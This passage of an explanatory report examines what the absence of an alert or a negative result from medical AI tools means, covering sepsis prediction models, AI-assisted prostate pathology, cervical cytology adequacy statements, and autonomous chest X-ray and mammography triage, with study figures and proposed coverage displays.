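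| 06:30 | Her blood pressure is 88/50 and she is confused | 46 | An alert |

At 01:00, the model detected the problem, but the hospital's rule suppressed the alert. At 05:00, alerts were working again, but the model was still using measurements from 03:00 and blood tests from the previous morning. The nurse saw no alert either time. She had made a reasonable decision at 21:00 and had no way to know that the score later rose above the one she dismissed.

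Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated muting version 2 of Epic's model for eight hours after every alert, whatever the response, at three hospitals near Boston. They compared each score with what happened in the next eight hours. Muting lowered the average AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so the mute hides alerts when they matter most. A hospital that mutes only dismissed alerts might see a smaller drop.

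### How much silence lowers the chance of sepsis

The best-known test of version 1 is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but never flagged 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the alert threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, so an unusually strict setting does not explain the misses.

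*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two Houston emergency departments, where 3,180 of 5,433 septic patients had no alert. For about half of the septic patients who did have an alert, it came after the onset of sepsis.

The counts from these studies and from the Boston study of version 2 show how much a doctor could learn from not getting an alert.

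| | Patients with sepsis | Patients with sepsis among those with no alert | Reduction in the odds of sepsis | Septic patients with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 18 | 1.2-fold | 67% |
| Houston, version 1 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 44 | 1.6-fold | 59% |
| Boston, version 2 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 69 | 2.3-fold | 38% |

Even the largest of these reductions is slightly smaller than the 2.5-fold reduction from the weakest haemorrhage tool in the Stockholm comparison. The Houston result still corresponds to a negative predictive value of 97.7%, but a randomly firing alert reached 98% in Ostermayer and colleagues' simulation.

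These figures describe a whole stay, including time after clinicians had recognised the sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how version 1 performed before that point. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and gradually removed the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

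| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% |

The last row is the most relevant to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis. For the patients in that row, the model gave no alert in four cases out of five, and its scores were no better than chance at distinguishing these patients from those who never developed sepsis.

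Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent skill came from detecting that a doctor had already acted. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that the lack of data early in a stay was another reason for the drop. For both reasons, the absence of an alert is least informative before anyone has started to investigate.

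### Newer versions

Version 2 is clearly better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, version 2's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. The older results remain relevant because more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 had version 2.

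At thresholds chosen to detect 60% of cases, the absence of an alert from version 2 lowered the odds of sepsis by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4, calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. It was less informative about the next few hours, because 56% to 75% of the scores calculated within four hours before a patient became septic were below the threshold, depending on the hospital system. One high score can be enough for a patient to count as detected, even if many of their scores shortly before becoming ill were low.

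The 60% also leaves out patients who became septic during the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advised against using first-hour scores without one. This removed 9.8% of septic patients at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If those patients count as having no alert, the model would have flagged about 54% of septic patients at Emory and 42% at Michigan before onset. Many of the excluded patients may have been too obviously ill on arrival to need an alert. But the absence of an alert during the first hour is not evidence about whether a patient has sepsis.

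Performance also depends on the patients. In the Boston study, version 2 detected 67% of sepsis cases in people over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, although the younger group had just 54 cases. Wong and colleagues found weaker results at specialist referral centres, where patients are more complex and more of them develop sepsis after admission. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients. Silence can therefore be least reliable for the patients at highest risk.

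As in the imaging studies, researchers can overlook cases that both the software and the staff missed. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics.

### TREWS and prompt responses to alerts

TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins, is often cited as evidence that sepsis models save lives. Adams and colleagues evaluated it at five hospitals in 2022. Their main analysis compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly with patients whose alert was not confirmed promptly. According to Boussina and colleagues, patients with a confirmed alert had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays. The review *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that deaths were reduced by about 18% and antibiotics began 1.85 hours sooner.

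Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it cannot show how the absence of an alert affected care. It also leaves some doubt about whether alerts help, because clinicians may respond faster when a patient's illness is obvious or when the ward is quiet. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, but they did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded.

### COMPOSER and "indeterminate"

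COMPOSER uses a form of conformal prediction to decide whether to give a score. Before calculating a risk, it compares the patient's data with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the data are too unlike both sets, it returns "indeterminate". Unusual measurements, data-entry errors and many missing values can cause this.

In tests on six groups of patients from two health systems, the model labelled roughly 20% of hourly assessments indeterminate in patients without sepsis and 8% in those with it. The difference arose partly because Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored examples to favour sensitivity, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases. Across the six groups, a median of 1.1% of septic patients were labelled indeterminate for the whole period before sepsis. The model missed fewer than 10% of septic patients altogether.

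The abstention rate can change sharply at other hospitals. Dalal, Khaleghi Ardabili and Bonavia (2024), in *Time-Series Deep Learning and Conformal Prediction for Improved Sepsis Diagnosis*, added a similar option to their own model. The option made little difference on data from the original hospital but left 16% of patients indeterminate in data from a large group of other US hospitals.

The San Diego team introduced COMPOSER's alerts in December 2022. Over the next five months, 9.5% of 1,152 septic patients died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The team estimated that 22 more patients survived as a result. Nurses in the two departments received about 235 alerts a month in total, or fewer than two per nurse, and said they would notify a doctor immediately for more than half of them.

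The expected figure comes from a statistical model that adjusted for season, age, severity and other factors. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the unadjusted fall was 0.8 percentage points, less than half the headline figure of 1.9. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other. The study had no comparison group of similar patients treated at the same time, so some of the improvement could have come from the training and attention that accompanied the launch.

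Unlike the main TREWS analysis, this study counted septic patients whether or not they had an alert, so any harm from silence would have reduced the measured benefit. The same is probably true of many studies in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis in which alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality across 18 studies. As in mammography, an overall benefit could still hide harm to the patients the system missed.

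The deployment provides little evidence about how useful an "indeterminate" result is to a nurse. Alerts appeared only for scores above the threshold, so an indeterminate hour probably looked the same as a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged that it was not obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggested separating indeterminate results caused by missing data from the others, since a nurse or doctor could order the missing tests.

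*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version in which a language model evaluates sepsis alongside conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and a clot in the lungs, when COMPOSER's score falls in a range where it is a poor guide. This addresses uncertain scores, but not patients whose data are too unfamiliar to score.

### Whether silence delays treatment

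Suppose a hospital finds that septic patients without an alert receive antibiotics two hours later than those with one. The lack of an alert may have reassured the staff. The patients may also have had unusual symptoms that were hard for both staff and software to recognise. With version 1 of Epic's model, the delay could even have caused the lack of an alert, because an antibiotic order was one of the inputs that raised the score.

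Raw comparisons of patients with and without alerts can be misleading. *Defining the impact of delayed antibiotic administration* covered 2,255 patients with suspected infection. Of those without an alert, 0.6% died, compared with 5.3% of those with one. The patients without an alert were less ill, so their lower death rate doesn't show that the absence of an alert protected them.

Shimabukuro, Kangelaris and colleagues, in *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, studied 7,084 emergency patients who all had an alert at some point. Patients whose alert came before antibiotics were treated a median of 0.9 hours later than patients whose alert came afterwards. This doesn't necessarily mean the alert slowed treatment. If a doctor gives antibiotics within minutes, the alert has little time to come first, so the group with earlier alerts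 will contain more patients who were treated slowly. Late alerts were also more common when the first vital signs looked normal. Only 10% of patients with late alerts met two SIRS criteria on arrival, compared with 48% of the others. Alert timing therefore depends on both the illness and the speed of treatment.

To separate these explanations, a hospital could run a silent trial before switching on the alerts, and record which septic patients crossed the threshold in each period. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

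| Median time to antibiotics | Silent trial | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients who crossed the threshold | 3.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Septic patients who never crossed it | 4.5 hours | 5.0 hours |

The model could not have influenced staff during the silent trial, so the 1.5-hour gap must have another cause, such as symptoms that are hard to recognise. The half-hour increase in the bottom row may be the effect of silence. The hospital would need a model that ignores treatment orders, or would need to remove those inputs, because faster treatment after an alert could otherwise change which patients cross the threshold.

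Something else could have slowed treatment in the second period, such as a busy winter. Randomly assigning wards or departments to have alerts on or off over the same period would solve this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that did this and found that 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour with alerts, compared with about 60% without. To study the effect of silence, researchers would run the model in the background in both groups and separately compare the patients who stayed below the alert threshold.

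Comparing patients just below the threshold with those just above it is easier, since scores of 24 and 26 indicate nearly the same risk. But this would measure only the effect of getting an alert. It could not show whether patients with no alert would have been better off in a hospital without a sepsis model.

The main obstacle to a trial is the small number of cases. If COMPOSER misses fewer than 10% of septic patients, it would have missed at most about 115 in its two departments over five months. A trial would probably need many hospitals or several years. It would also need reviewers to examine deaths and unexpected transfers to intensive care without seeing the scores, because a definition of sepsis that requires antibiotics would leave out untreated patients.

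### A continuous coverage display

A coverage statement written once would be out of date within minutes, so a sepsis model needs a status that updates with each score. At 05:30, the woman on the surgical ward could have had this line in her record:

> **Sepsis model: below alert threshold, using old data**
>
> **Last score:** 19 at 05:30 (alert at 25)
>
> **Data used:** vital signs from 03:00; blood count from 07:00 yesterday; lactate never measured
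>
> **Alerts:** on since 05:00; muted from 21:00 to 05:00
>
> **While muted:** score reached 31 at 01:00

The last entry is the most useful because it gives the nurse a reason to check on the patient immediately. The time of the last score would reveal a broken connection, and the age of the data would show when a recent score depends on old measurements. For other patients, the first line might be "not scored: outside monitored area", "indeterminate: too many missing results" or "alerts off: sepsis treatment started". The system already needs most of this information to decide whether to send an alert.

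The obvious objection is alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false ones. With version 2 of Epic's model, staff would already have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. COMPOSER's developers found that about 15% of hourly assessments in emergency patients without sepsis were indeterminate. In a department with 30 patients, that would mean four or five indeterminate results at any time. Pop-ups for each one would soon outnumber the sepsis alerts, which averaged about eight a day across both San Diego departments.

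A status line does not have to interrupt anyone. It could stay grey in the record and appear on the list that nurses use at handover, when they are already reviewing each patient. But busy staff may never look at it, especially if they rarely open the record of a patient who seems well. The hospital could reserve interruptions for a few situations that call for action, such as a score that rises above the one a nurse dismissed, or a patient with a fever and no recent blood count. Before switching on each rule, the hospital could use past data to count how many extra interruptions it would cause.

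The display could also reassure people too much. A green tick beside "scored at 05:30, all data current" might look like a clean bill of health, although 38% of septic patients in the Boston study had no alert from a model that was running normally. The hospital should use the words "below alert threshold" instead of a tick. It should also compare the display with a blank screen by measuring how soon staff recheck patients whose data are old and how often they miss sepsis when the data are current.

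## Pathology, where a negative depends on what was sampled

A biopsy can come back negative because the sample missed the cancer. The software analyses an image of one thin slice from a small piece of an organ, and the cancer may be elsewhere. Laboratories had this problem long before AI, and those that screen for cervical cancer have used a standard statement of sample quality since 1988.

### From the needle to the output

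In a prostate biopsy, a urologist typically uses a hollow needle to remove about 12 cylinders of tissue, called cores. If each is 1 mm wide and 15 mm long, together they contain about 0.14 ml of tissue, or 0.35% of a 40 ml prostate. Each later step can further reduce how much of the prostate is examined.

| Step | What happens | What a negative cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The needle removes cores | Cancer between the cores |
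| Sectioning | The laboratory cuts thin slices at several depths, called levels | Cancer at other depths |
| Staining | Two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), make the cells visible | Cancer that needs antibody stains to identify |
| Scanning | A scanner photographs the slide | Blurred areas and slides that nobody scanned |
| Tissue detection | Software separates tissue from blank glass | Tissue it mistakes for background |
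| Classification | Software scores the tissue | Lesions it misses or does not report |

Perincheri, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, measured several of these losses at Yale. They ran Paige Prostate on 1,876 cores from 118 patients. Yale's pathologists had examined three stained levels of each core, but the team scanned only the middle one. The software classified 1,399 cores as "not suspicious". In 46 of those, the pathologists had originally diagnosed cancer or atypical glands (which may turn out to be cancer).

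| Reason for the wrong negative | Cancer | Atypical glands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan unreadable | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Lesion not on the scanned level | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Lesion visible but missed | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The software's classification caused only 11 of the 46 wrong negatives. The team excluded the unreadable scans and counted the negatives for the 19 cores without a visible lesion as correct, which gave a negative predictive value of 99.2%, or one wrong negative in 126. This figure measures the classifier fairly, but a doctor who wants to know whether the core contains a lesion needs the uncorrected figure of 46 in 1,399, or one in 30.

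The software warns about images that look very different from those used to develop it, but it flagged only seven of the 16 unreadable cancers. It also labelled 138 of the 140 cores with no prostate glands "not suspicious". The published totals imply that at least 33 of these had no warning. The results were literally true, but these cores contained nothing in which the software could have found prostate cancer.

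Scanning every stained level would close one of these gaps but cost more. NICE's *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from the body that evaluates treatments for England's health service, gives a typical starting price of £1 per slide. With one level per slide, analysing three levels from each of 12 cores instead of one would raise the fee from £12 to £36, excluding scanning and storage.

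Some slides never reach the software. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), a Brazilian study of Paige Prostate, reports that 21 of 682 slides had no AI result. Twelve image files were not transferred, six were corrupted, one slide was missing, one was broken, and the scanner skipped one.

Tissue detection can fail even with a good scan. Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran the same cancer-grading model on tissue outlines from two methods, a traditional one based on brightness and a neural network. The traditional method found no tissue on 138 of 27,272 slides, and the network found none on 24. A program can easily report an error when no tissue is detected, but finding only part of the tissue is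 more dangerous because the model still produces a result. On three of the cancer slides shown in the paper, the traditional method missed a large piece of tissue and the model classified the slide as benign. With the network's outlines, the model graded at least two of the three correctly.

Such cases are uncommon. Changing the method altered the grade of 3.5% of cancer slides, and each method was right about equally often, so overall accuracy barely changed. Boman and colleagues suggest showing pathologists an outline of the tissue the software analysed. Pathologists could check the outline at a glance, unlike most coverage statements.

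### The Bethesda adequacy statement

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory checks them for changes that could lead to cancer. These changes usually begin in the transformation zone, an area where one type of surface cell replaces another. A sample without cells from this zone might therefore seem a poor basis for a negative result.

The Bethesda System, a standard format for reporting these tests, requires a statement of adequacy with every result. Solomon, Davey and colleagues, in *The 2001 Bethesda System Terminology for Reporting Results of Cervical Cytology*, set out two categories:

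- **Satisfactory for evaluation**, with a note on whether transformation-zone cells are present. Blood or inflammation that hides some of the cells can also go here.
- **Unsatisfactory for evaluation**, with the reason. The report distinguishes a sample that the laboratory rejected without processing from one that it examined but could not judge.

A satisfactory sample needs about 5,000 squamous (surface) cells in a liquid-based preparation, or 8,000 to 12,000 on a conventional smear. A sample is unsatisfactory if something hides more than 75% of the cells. The transformation zone counts as present if the sample contains at least ten well-preserved cells from it or from the canal above.

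The negative result, "negative for intraepithelial lesion or malignancy", names what the laboratory looked for. Solomon and colleagues also warn that the test is unreliable for disease of the womb lining. Together, these elements form a coverage statement that names the target, describes the sample and records whether the examination succeeded. If a computer scanned the slide, the report should also name the system and give its result. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) includes fields for sample adequacy and the imaging system in its report template.

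An earlier version of the Bethesda System had a middle category, "satisfactory but limited by", which laboratories used mostly for samples without transformation-zone cells. Critics called the term an oxymoron, according to Eurocytology's *Forum*. Solomon and colleagues report that the category confused clinicians and led to unnecessary repeat tests, so the 2001 workshop removed it. The limitation then became easier to overlook. *The 2001 Bethesda System Terminology*, a guide for family doctors, advised them to read the full report carefully, because a sample could now be "satisfactory" without any transformation-zone cells.

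The note therefore changed follow-up, but there is little sign that it improved outcomes. In the Australian state of Victoria, a laboratory service gave practitioners better sampling instruments and training. *Cytological reporting of cervical abnormalities according to endocervical status* (Mitchell and Medley, 1993) found that the share of smears with cells from the cervical canal rose from about half to more than three quarters, but the rate of high-grade abnormalities did not rise. Reports of abnormal glandular cells, which come from the canal, increased, but the change was not statistically significant. A before-and-after comparison like this could miss a modest benefit.

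Later studies with longer follow-up found no higher risk of a later high-grade lesion when a sample lacked transformation zone cells, according to *Tips for best practices on absent transformation zone* from ASCCP, a US society of cervical disease specialists. Some found a lower risk. This may be due to differences between the patients, since age and pregnancy affect whether the cells appear in a sample.

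When a negative smear contains no transformation-zone cells, ASCCP's advice now depends mainly on the woman's age and whether she is infected with human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. A woman under 30 continues routine screening. A woman aged 30 or over should have an HPV test if she has not had one, and she returns to routine screening if it is negative.

A limitation can be true, precisely defined and anatomically plausible, yet make little difference to risk. Developers who write AI coverage statements should expect this of some limitations they list, and should remove the ones that only lead to extra tests. The unreadable scans at Yale were a limitation that did matter, because they included 16 known cancers.

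### Slides that a machine files as negative

In 1998, the FDA approved AutoPap, later called FocalPoint, for first-line screening of cytology slides. It ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal, and laboratories could file up to 25% of them as negative without human review.

The machine also selected at least 15% of slides for a second human reading as a quality check. Because it chose them from the higher-ranked slides, the check was good at catching human mistakes but would rarely have tested a slide that nobody had read. Naming the instrument in a Bethesda report matters most for unread slides, because the name may be the clinician's only clue that a machine alone produced the negative result.

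### What FDA authorised in 2021

Paige Prostate leaves every slide for a pathologist to read. When it finds nothing suspicious, the viewer displays "Not Suspicious for Cancer - Area of Interest Not Available", according to FDA's decision summary. A pathologist could mistake "Area of Interest Not Available" for a technical fault. The message also omits which levels the laboratory scanned.

The September 2021 authorisation covers only H&E-stained prostate needle biopsies, scanned on a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and displayed in Paige's own viewer. The Yale and Brazilian teams used a Leica scanner, so they did not directly test the product as FDA authorised it. The software does not grade or measure cancer.

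The manufacturer tested the software alone on 311 cancer slides, about half of them with tumours no larger than 0.5 mm, and on 417 benign slides. The manufacturer counted 17 false negatives, for a sensitivity of 94.5%. On eight of the 17, the software flagged the slide but marked the wrong place, which would still prompt a pathologist to look again. The other nine (2.9% of the cancer slides) received a negative output.

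In the reader study, 16 pathologists examined 171 cancer slides and 356 benign ones. They read each slide unaided and then immediately again with the software's result. Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, with no significant change in specificity. The study counted a request for more tests as a positive answer, and most of the gain came from pathologists who switched from "no cancer" to requesting more tests. The FDA expected a substantially smaller benefit per patient, because patients have many cores and pathologists can normally order extra stains.

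The published averages also imply that the 16 pathologists together corrected a missed cancer in about 213 readings but withdrew a correct suspicion in about 12. The summary does not link those 12 to particular outputs, but a negative from the software is the most likely cause. If the software missed 2.9% of these slides too, it would have missed about five, which would account for about 80 readings across the 16 pathologists. Wrong negatives would then have reversed a correct suspicion in up to 15% of those readings.

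The study could not test whether pathologists search less after a negative, because they had already finished searching. It also excluded slides with blur, folds or other scanning problems, which caused 16 of the wrong negatives at Yale.

In Brazil, the software classified 379 biopsy regions as benign, and two of them contained cancer. One cancer was outside the prostate, and the other looked like shrunken benign glands. In each of these patients, the software had flagged another region. It also led to the discovery of cancer in four patients whom pathologists had not diagnosed. At Yale, it flagged at least one core in 84 of the 86 patients with cancer. A missed core can still matter when another is positive, because doctors use the amount and location of cancer to choose between monitoring and treatment. Paige employees co-wrote both studies.

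### Pathologists who see a wrong result

In an early experiment published in 2020, Kiani and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions made pathologists less accurate at distinguishing two types of liver cancer. Both possible answers were cancer, so the errors were not false negatives.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists read 115 biopsies, mostly from the larynx, with and without AI, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The AI classified each slide as normal, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal cells that may become cancer), or invasive cancer. Sensitivity for cancer was 82.7% without AI and 88.8% with it.

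The AI's own sensitivity implies that it missed six of the 39 cancers, so the pathologists made 48 readings with a wrong AI result on the screen. They found the cancer in 29 of these readings and missed it in 19. The same pathologist had apparently found the cancer without the AI in only five of those 19, so the AI cannot account for all 19 misses.

Some of the six wrong results were less dangerous than a true negative. A specialist who accepted "high-grade dysplasia" for a cancer had still identified a serious lesion. Two less experienced pathologists accepted "low-grade dysplasia" or "normal", which could delay treatment. The AI also called three high-grade dysplasias cancer, and the pathologists corrected all three. (The published specificity implies six such errors, so the contrast with the missed cancers is uncertain.)

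All six missed cancers had low confidence scores, which the pathologists could see. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up warning for such cases. It would be safer for the AI to abstain, though this would also withhold some correct results.

There is still little evidence on how often this happens in routine work. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), which tested another prostate system without pathologists using it, describes automation bias in pathology as "incompletely characterised".

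### A negative prostate biopsy report

Suppose a 66-year-old man has 12 prostate biopsy cores taken because of a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate disease. The laboratory stains three levels of each core and scans the middle one. One scan is out of focus, and another core contains no prostate glands. The AI finds nothing on the other ten scans, and the pathologist sees no cancer on any slide. The report could read as follows.

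> **Diagnosis (pathologist):** no cancer seen in 12 cores. Core 9 contains no prostate glands, so that site remains unsampled. Cancer elsewhere in the prostate is still possible.
>
> **AI result:** nothing suspicious on the one level analysed from each of 10 cores
>
> **Cores covered by AI:** 1 to 8, 10 and 11
>
> **Cores not covered by AI:** 9 (no prostate glands) and 12 (scan out of focus; pathologist read the glass slides)
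>
> **Levels:** AI analysed level 3 only. The pathologist read levels 1, 3 and 5. Levels 2 and 4 are unstained and in storage.
>
> **AI looked for:** prostate adenocarcinoma and atypical glands suspicious for it
>
> **AI did not report:** high-grade prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia (abnormal cells within the glands), inflammation or other types of tumour
>
> **Tissue check:** pathologist confirmed that the software's outline included all the tissue on the 10 scans
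>
> **Software and scanner:** [names and version numbers]

The urologist mainly needs the first entry, which gives the unsampled site and a reason to keep monitoring the patient if his PSA continues to rise. The other entries are for the pathologist and anyone who reviews the case later. If a second pathologist finds a small cancer on level 5, the report will show that the software never analysed that level, and the laboratory can count the case as a gap in coverage instead of a classification error.

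## Negative results that no clinician reads

In the biopsy example, a pathologist read all 12 cores, including the two that the software could not assess. Some products now issue negative results that nobody checks. If the image shows something the software does not look for, nobody will see it unless the patient comes back with symptoms.

A product used this way needs to check for everything the referring doctor would expect a radiologist to report. Software that looks for four kinds of bleeding can be useful for triage, but it could not replace a radiologist's reading of a head CT even if it detected every bleed.

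In a Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) used a version of Lunit's software that scores only ten abnormalities, each from 0 to 100. They treated a chest X-ray as normal if its highest score was low enough, which Lunit had not designed the product to do. With a cautious cut-off, the software cleared 314 of 1,670 X-rays. Four of these had urgent findings, including a mass at the root of the left lung that a CT scan confirmed. The software checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest, which may be why it missed the mass. If so, scoring the ten abnormalities more accurately would not have helped.

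According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, scans chest X-rays for 75 abnormalities, writes a report if it finds none and otherwise forwards the X-ray to a radiologist. But radiologists also use information that is not in the image, such as earlier X-rays. ChestLink does not process these, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), so it cannot tell that a faint shadow has grown.

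Whether a normal X-ray is enough also depends on why it was ordered. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* describes software that must determine that "the patient is healthy without any doubt", but a chest X-ray cannot establish that, whether software or a radiologist reads it.

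### Choosing a threshold for chest X-rays

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of these (99.1%), while the original reports had identified 72.3%. For the 617 X-rays with critical findings, ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.8% and the reports' was 93.5%.

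The difference between ChestLink's 99.1% sensitivity and the radiology reports' 72.3% overstates the software's advantage. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* includes the researchers' caveats. Radiologists at these hospitals do not routinely report unremarkable findings, which made up 190 of their 299 misses. ChestLink also flagged more than nine X-rays in ten, and a radiologist who did the same would miss very little too. The software cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, while the reports correctly described 91.8% of them as normal.

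ChestLink labelled 130 X-rays normal, and ten of those results (one in 13) were wrong. Nine missed only minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth missed a subtle pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, whose X-ray the radiologist had also reported as normal. The rate of critical misses was one in 130, but because this is based on a single case, the true rate could be as high as 4%.

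Plesner's team then studied where to set the threshold. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) covers 1,961 patients and a commercial tool that the vendor had adapted to give one overall probability of a "remarkable" finding. The team counted certain minor findings as unremarkable, so clearing an X-ray that showed only those findings was not an error. The last three columns below are calculated from the published sensitivities and counts.

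| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of all X-rays cleared | Wrong results among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% | 1 in 180 |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | 12 | 18% | 1 in 30 |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | 25 | 21% | 1 in 16 |

If a hospital lowered its sensitivity target from 99.0% to 98.0%, the software would clear about 54 more X-rays, and about 13 of them, or one in four, would have a remarkable finding. The hospital could miss this if it read the change as one more error per hundred, or if it looked only at the average error rate at 98.0%, which includes the easy X-rays that the software would have cleared anyway. When choosing between two thresholds, a hospital should look at the error rate among the X-rays that only the looser one clears.

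One of those X-rays belonged to a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that resembled harmless thickening of the lung's lining. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that the radiologist had referred her for a CT scan. The software would have cleared her X-ray at 98.0% but not at 99.0%.

### Equal sensitivity, more serious misses

The original reports in the second Danish study had a sensitivity of 87.2%. The team set the software to the same sensitivity, so the reports and the software each missed 158 remarkable X-rays. A radiologist graded the misses without knowing which came from the software and which from the reports. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor, checked the patient's file for action already taken, or stated that the patient needed follow-up imaging.

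| Grade of missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

Plesner thinks this is because radiologists interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's condition and the software does not. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a new fever will look hard for pneumonia and may not mention an old scar. Radiologists probably saw some of the 100 insignificant "misses" in the reports and decided to leave them out. There is no such reason for the software to miss minor findings more often than dangerous ones.

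A single error figure is therefore a poor way to compare software with a radiologist. The software's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level, 1.1% of remarkable X-rays, only when its sensitivity reached 95.4%. At that setting it would miss about 57 remarkable X-rays, roughly a third as many as the radiologists, but make about the same number of critical misses. A hospital that required only that the software's sensitivity be no worse than a radiologist's could double its critical misses while meeting its target. The exact ratio is uncertain because one radiologist did all the grading, but a hospital should set a separate limit on critical misses.

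### Gross and net misses in mammography

Radiologists would also have missed some of the cancers that the software misses. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) account for this with three measures in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*.

- **Caseload reduction rate:** the share of all examinations that the software removes from radiologists' reading.
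- **Gross false omission rate:** the share of removed examinations in which the woman has cancer. This is the ordinary FOR.
- **Net false omission rate:** the same share after subtracting the cancers that radiologists would also have missed.

An open-source model called Mirai gave a risk score to each of 114,229 screening mammograms from San Francisco, 864 of which were from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Researchers then simulated leaving the mammograms that scored at or below a threshold unread. The radiologists' original decisions showed which cancers they had found.

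| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms removed (caseload reduction) | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% (1 in 839) | 0.26% (1 in 382) |
| Cancers radiologists had also missed | 19 | 82 |
| Cancers radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% (1 in 1,371) | 0.17% (1 in 604) |
| Needless recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

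At the higher threshold, the net rate is 141 ÷ 85,220, or 0.17%. Radiologists had found 716 cancers in total, so the policy would lose about 20% of them, compared with 4% at the lower threshold. A screening programme should also ask what percentage of cancers would be lost, because omission rates are always low for a rare disease.

The net rate helps a programme decide whether radiologists should stop reading some mammograms, because it counts only the harm that the change would cause. A woman who has received an autonomous negative needs the gross rate, because it also counts cancers that a radiologist would have missed.

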